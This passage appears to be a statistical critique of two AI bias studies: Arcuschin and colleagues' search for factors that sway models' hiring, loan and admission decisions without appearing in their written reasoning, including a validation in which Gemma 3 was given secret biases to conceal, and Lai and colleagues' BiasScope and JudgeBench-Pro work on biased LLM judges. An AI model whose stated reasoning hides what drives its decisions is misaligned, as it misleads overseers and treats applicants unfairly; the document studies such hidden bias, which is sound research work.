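Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also use language models to propose and test biases automatically, but with much stricter statistics. They study models deciding whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student, rather than models acting as judges. They look for factors that sway a model's decision but rarely appear as reasons in its written reasoning. Their main experiments cover seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

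One model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts, such as the applicant's gender or a formal tone. Another writes two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Because both versions are rewrites, some side effects of rewriting cancel out. Arcuschin and colleagues then apply McNemar's test to the applications whose two versions received different decisions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts. They typically test 30 to 190 concepts per model, so each p-value must be below a limit between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

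To save computation, they begin with about 200 applications and double the number at each stage. Two rules can end a test early. The O'Brien–Fleming rule declares a concept significant before all the data are in, but only on very strong evidence. If z is the final cutoff and t is the share of applications used so far, the p-value has to be below

2 × [1 − Φ(z ÷ √t)].

With 20 concepts, this limit would be about 0.00002 halfway through and 0.0025 at the end. The futility rule drops a concept once its simulated chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. Together, the two rules save about a third of the computation.

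Arcuschin and colleagues detected 52 biases, using between 766 and 2,500 applications per concept. The effects range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and average 3.4. Since they corrected for multiple testing separately within each of the 21 combinations of model and task, one false positive among the 52 would be unsurprising.

They contrast their paired tests with BiasScope's "directional error rate comparisons" but consider the two approaches complementary. BiasScope changes the answers that a judge compares, while the paired tests change the application that a model decides on.

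To validate the method, they gave Gemma 3 27B secret and open instructions to favor certain applicants. The method handled 92.5 percent of the 80 cases correctly. It detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and filtered out all 40 open ones, as intended, because the model mentioned them. All six missed biases had statistically significant effects, so the misses came from the step that checks the model's reasoning. These results are reassuring about large effects, but they are weak evidence that the method can detect a 3-point bias, because the instructions told the model to "always" approve or reject certain applicants. Every case had a planted bias, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

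Five runs of the loan task with different random seeds found a gender bias every time, biases for English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice. No run contradicted another. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues regenerated the edits for nine hiring concepts with three seeds. The effects had an average standard deviation of 0.64 points, and none changed sign. On Gemma 3 12B, the five concepts that their method had not flagged in the main study had an average effect of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 points for the four it had flagged. A concept that fails a strict test may therefore still have an effect.

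### Why a third of the intervals include zero

All 52 detected biases passed a much stricter test than the usual 5 percent level, yet only 35 of them (67 percent) have published 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero.

This is because Arcuschin and colleagues computed the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is for independent samples, although they tested the same applications in pairs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often for minority applicants. The p-value on 1,490 applications is 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, which implies that roughly 10 percent of the decisions flipped. The published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but a paired interval would run from about 4.4 to 7.6. The 67 percent figure is therefore no reason to doubt the other 17 biases.

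The effect sizes deserve more caution because they will tend to be too high. Strict thresholds and early stopping favor concepts whose effects happened to come out large. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the sizes as lower bounds because their strict rules suppress borderline detections. That may well make the number of biases a lower bound, but it doesn't prevent the sizes from being overestimated.

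### The case for accepting any rise

A loose rule is useful for screening because a later test can remove a false bias but can't recover a real one that the screening rejected. On 620 pairs with a flip share of 20 percent, a Bonferroni-corrected test for 20 candidates accepts a true 2-point gap only 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for BiasScope's rule.

Lai and colleagues also offer evidence beyond the error-rate test. They trained two of their judges on UltraFeedback, a set of answer pairs with preference labels, using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the chosen answer. In a second version, the teacher first edited the data to add the biases in their library. The table gives error rates on RewardBench in percent.

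| Judge | Before training | Trained on original data | Trained on bias-edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.5 | 23.2 | 20.3 |

Training on the original data made both judges worse, and training on the edited data made them slightly better than before. Lai and colleagues conclude that the discovered biases are effective.

The improvement over the untrained judges is only 1.0 and 1.2 points. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, these differences would be significant only if fewer than about 8 and 11 percent of the verdicts changed, respectively. The improvement is also uneven, as Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 percent on reasoning but rose from 13.6 to 20.2 percent on safety. RewardBench isn't an independent test, because Lai and colleagues used the judges' errors on it to find the biases.

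The larger difference is between the two kinds of training data, at 7.3 points for Mistral-7B and 2.9 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. This suggests that the edited data as a whole are useful. But the judges may have learned only to penalize polished wrong answers, and training on neutral rewrites would show whether the named biases matter. The result is not evidence for any single bias, since a library of biases in which half the entries are false could still produce useful training data.

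### How many candidates failed?

Lai and colleagues also ran one round of BiasScope on different amounts of RM-Bench data. The table shows how many biases they accepted.

| Judge | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that more data helps to discover more biases. It may, but more data also gives the teacher more wrong verdicts to explain, so the teacher probably proposes more candidates, some of which will pass by chance. The same objection applies when they ask the judge to explain its wrong verdicts in more depth. This raised the number of accepted biases from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B.

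The number of rejected candidates would help to estimate how many accepted ones are false, but neither the paper nor the conference slides by Lai and colleagues give it. False candidates fail about as often as they pass, so if the rule rejected 30 candidates for a judge, up to about 30 of the accepted ones could be false.

Lai and colleagues list novelty bias and optimism bias among the biases discovered for Qwen3-8B but give no error rates for them, so these two may have failed the test. If they were the only failures, about two of the 14 accepted biases would probably be false, which fits the tiny gaps for moral licensing and stereotype bias. However, if the teacher's rewriting raises the error rate whatever the feature, false candidates will rarely fail, and a low number of failures won't show that few accepted biases are false.

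### JudgeBench-Pro selects pairs that a judge got wrong

Lai and colleagues use their benchmark JudgeBench-Pro as evidence that the biases carry over to stronger models. To build it, they took ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge whose original verdicts looked like guesses, and made ten edited versions of each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs. They kept the 1,341 of these 6,200 pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders, and 1,178 remained after the human review for matching answers.

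The table gives the error rates of five other judges in percent.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 8.5 |

Lai and colleagues report that four of the five judges did no better than random guessing. Three have error rates above 50 percent, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.1, has a rate within the range expected from guessing on 1,178 pairs. The average rise in error rate is 25.9 points.

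This rise is a poor estimate of how much the biases affect these judges, because the filter selected pairs that are hard for another language model. Judges tend to err on the same questions, so their error rates would rise on pairs selected this way even without an edit.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every judge errs on 80 percent of a hard quarter of the pairs and 10 percent of the rest, for an average error rate of 27.5 percent. A filtering judge gets 64 percent of the hard pairs and 1 percent of the easy ones wrong in both orders, so about 96 percent of the pairs it selects are hard. A second judge has an error rate of 77 percent on those pairs, even though nobody has edited the answers.

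For the same reason, 50 percent is a poor reference point. A judge that chose at random would err on half of the filtered pairs, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as Qwen3-32B would err on nearly all of them. The human review doesn't solve this problem. Lai and colleagues say it verified that the errors stemmed from bias, but the procedure they describe checks whether the two answers are equivalent, not why Qwen3-32B chose the wrong one.

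Selecting difficult pairs is a legitimate way to build a hard benchmark, and JudgeBench-Pro clearly separates Doubao-Seed-1.6 from GPT-4o. However, it ranks the five judges in the same order as JudgeBench, except that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. We would expect this if the filter mainly selected difficult questions, though stronger judges may also be less biased.

Testers could estimate the effect of selection by applying the same filter to the 620 unedited pairs and measuring the five judges on those that remain. If their error rates there were also close to 50 percent, selection would explain most of the rise. Filtering ten neutral rewrites of each pair would match JudgeBench-Pro more closely, because each question would have as many chances to be selected as it had there. Testers could measure the effect of the edits themselves by running the judges on all 6,200 unfiltered edited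 pairs, except those in which the edit had corrected the wrong answer.
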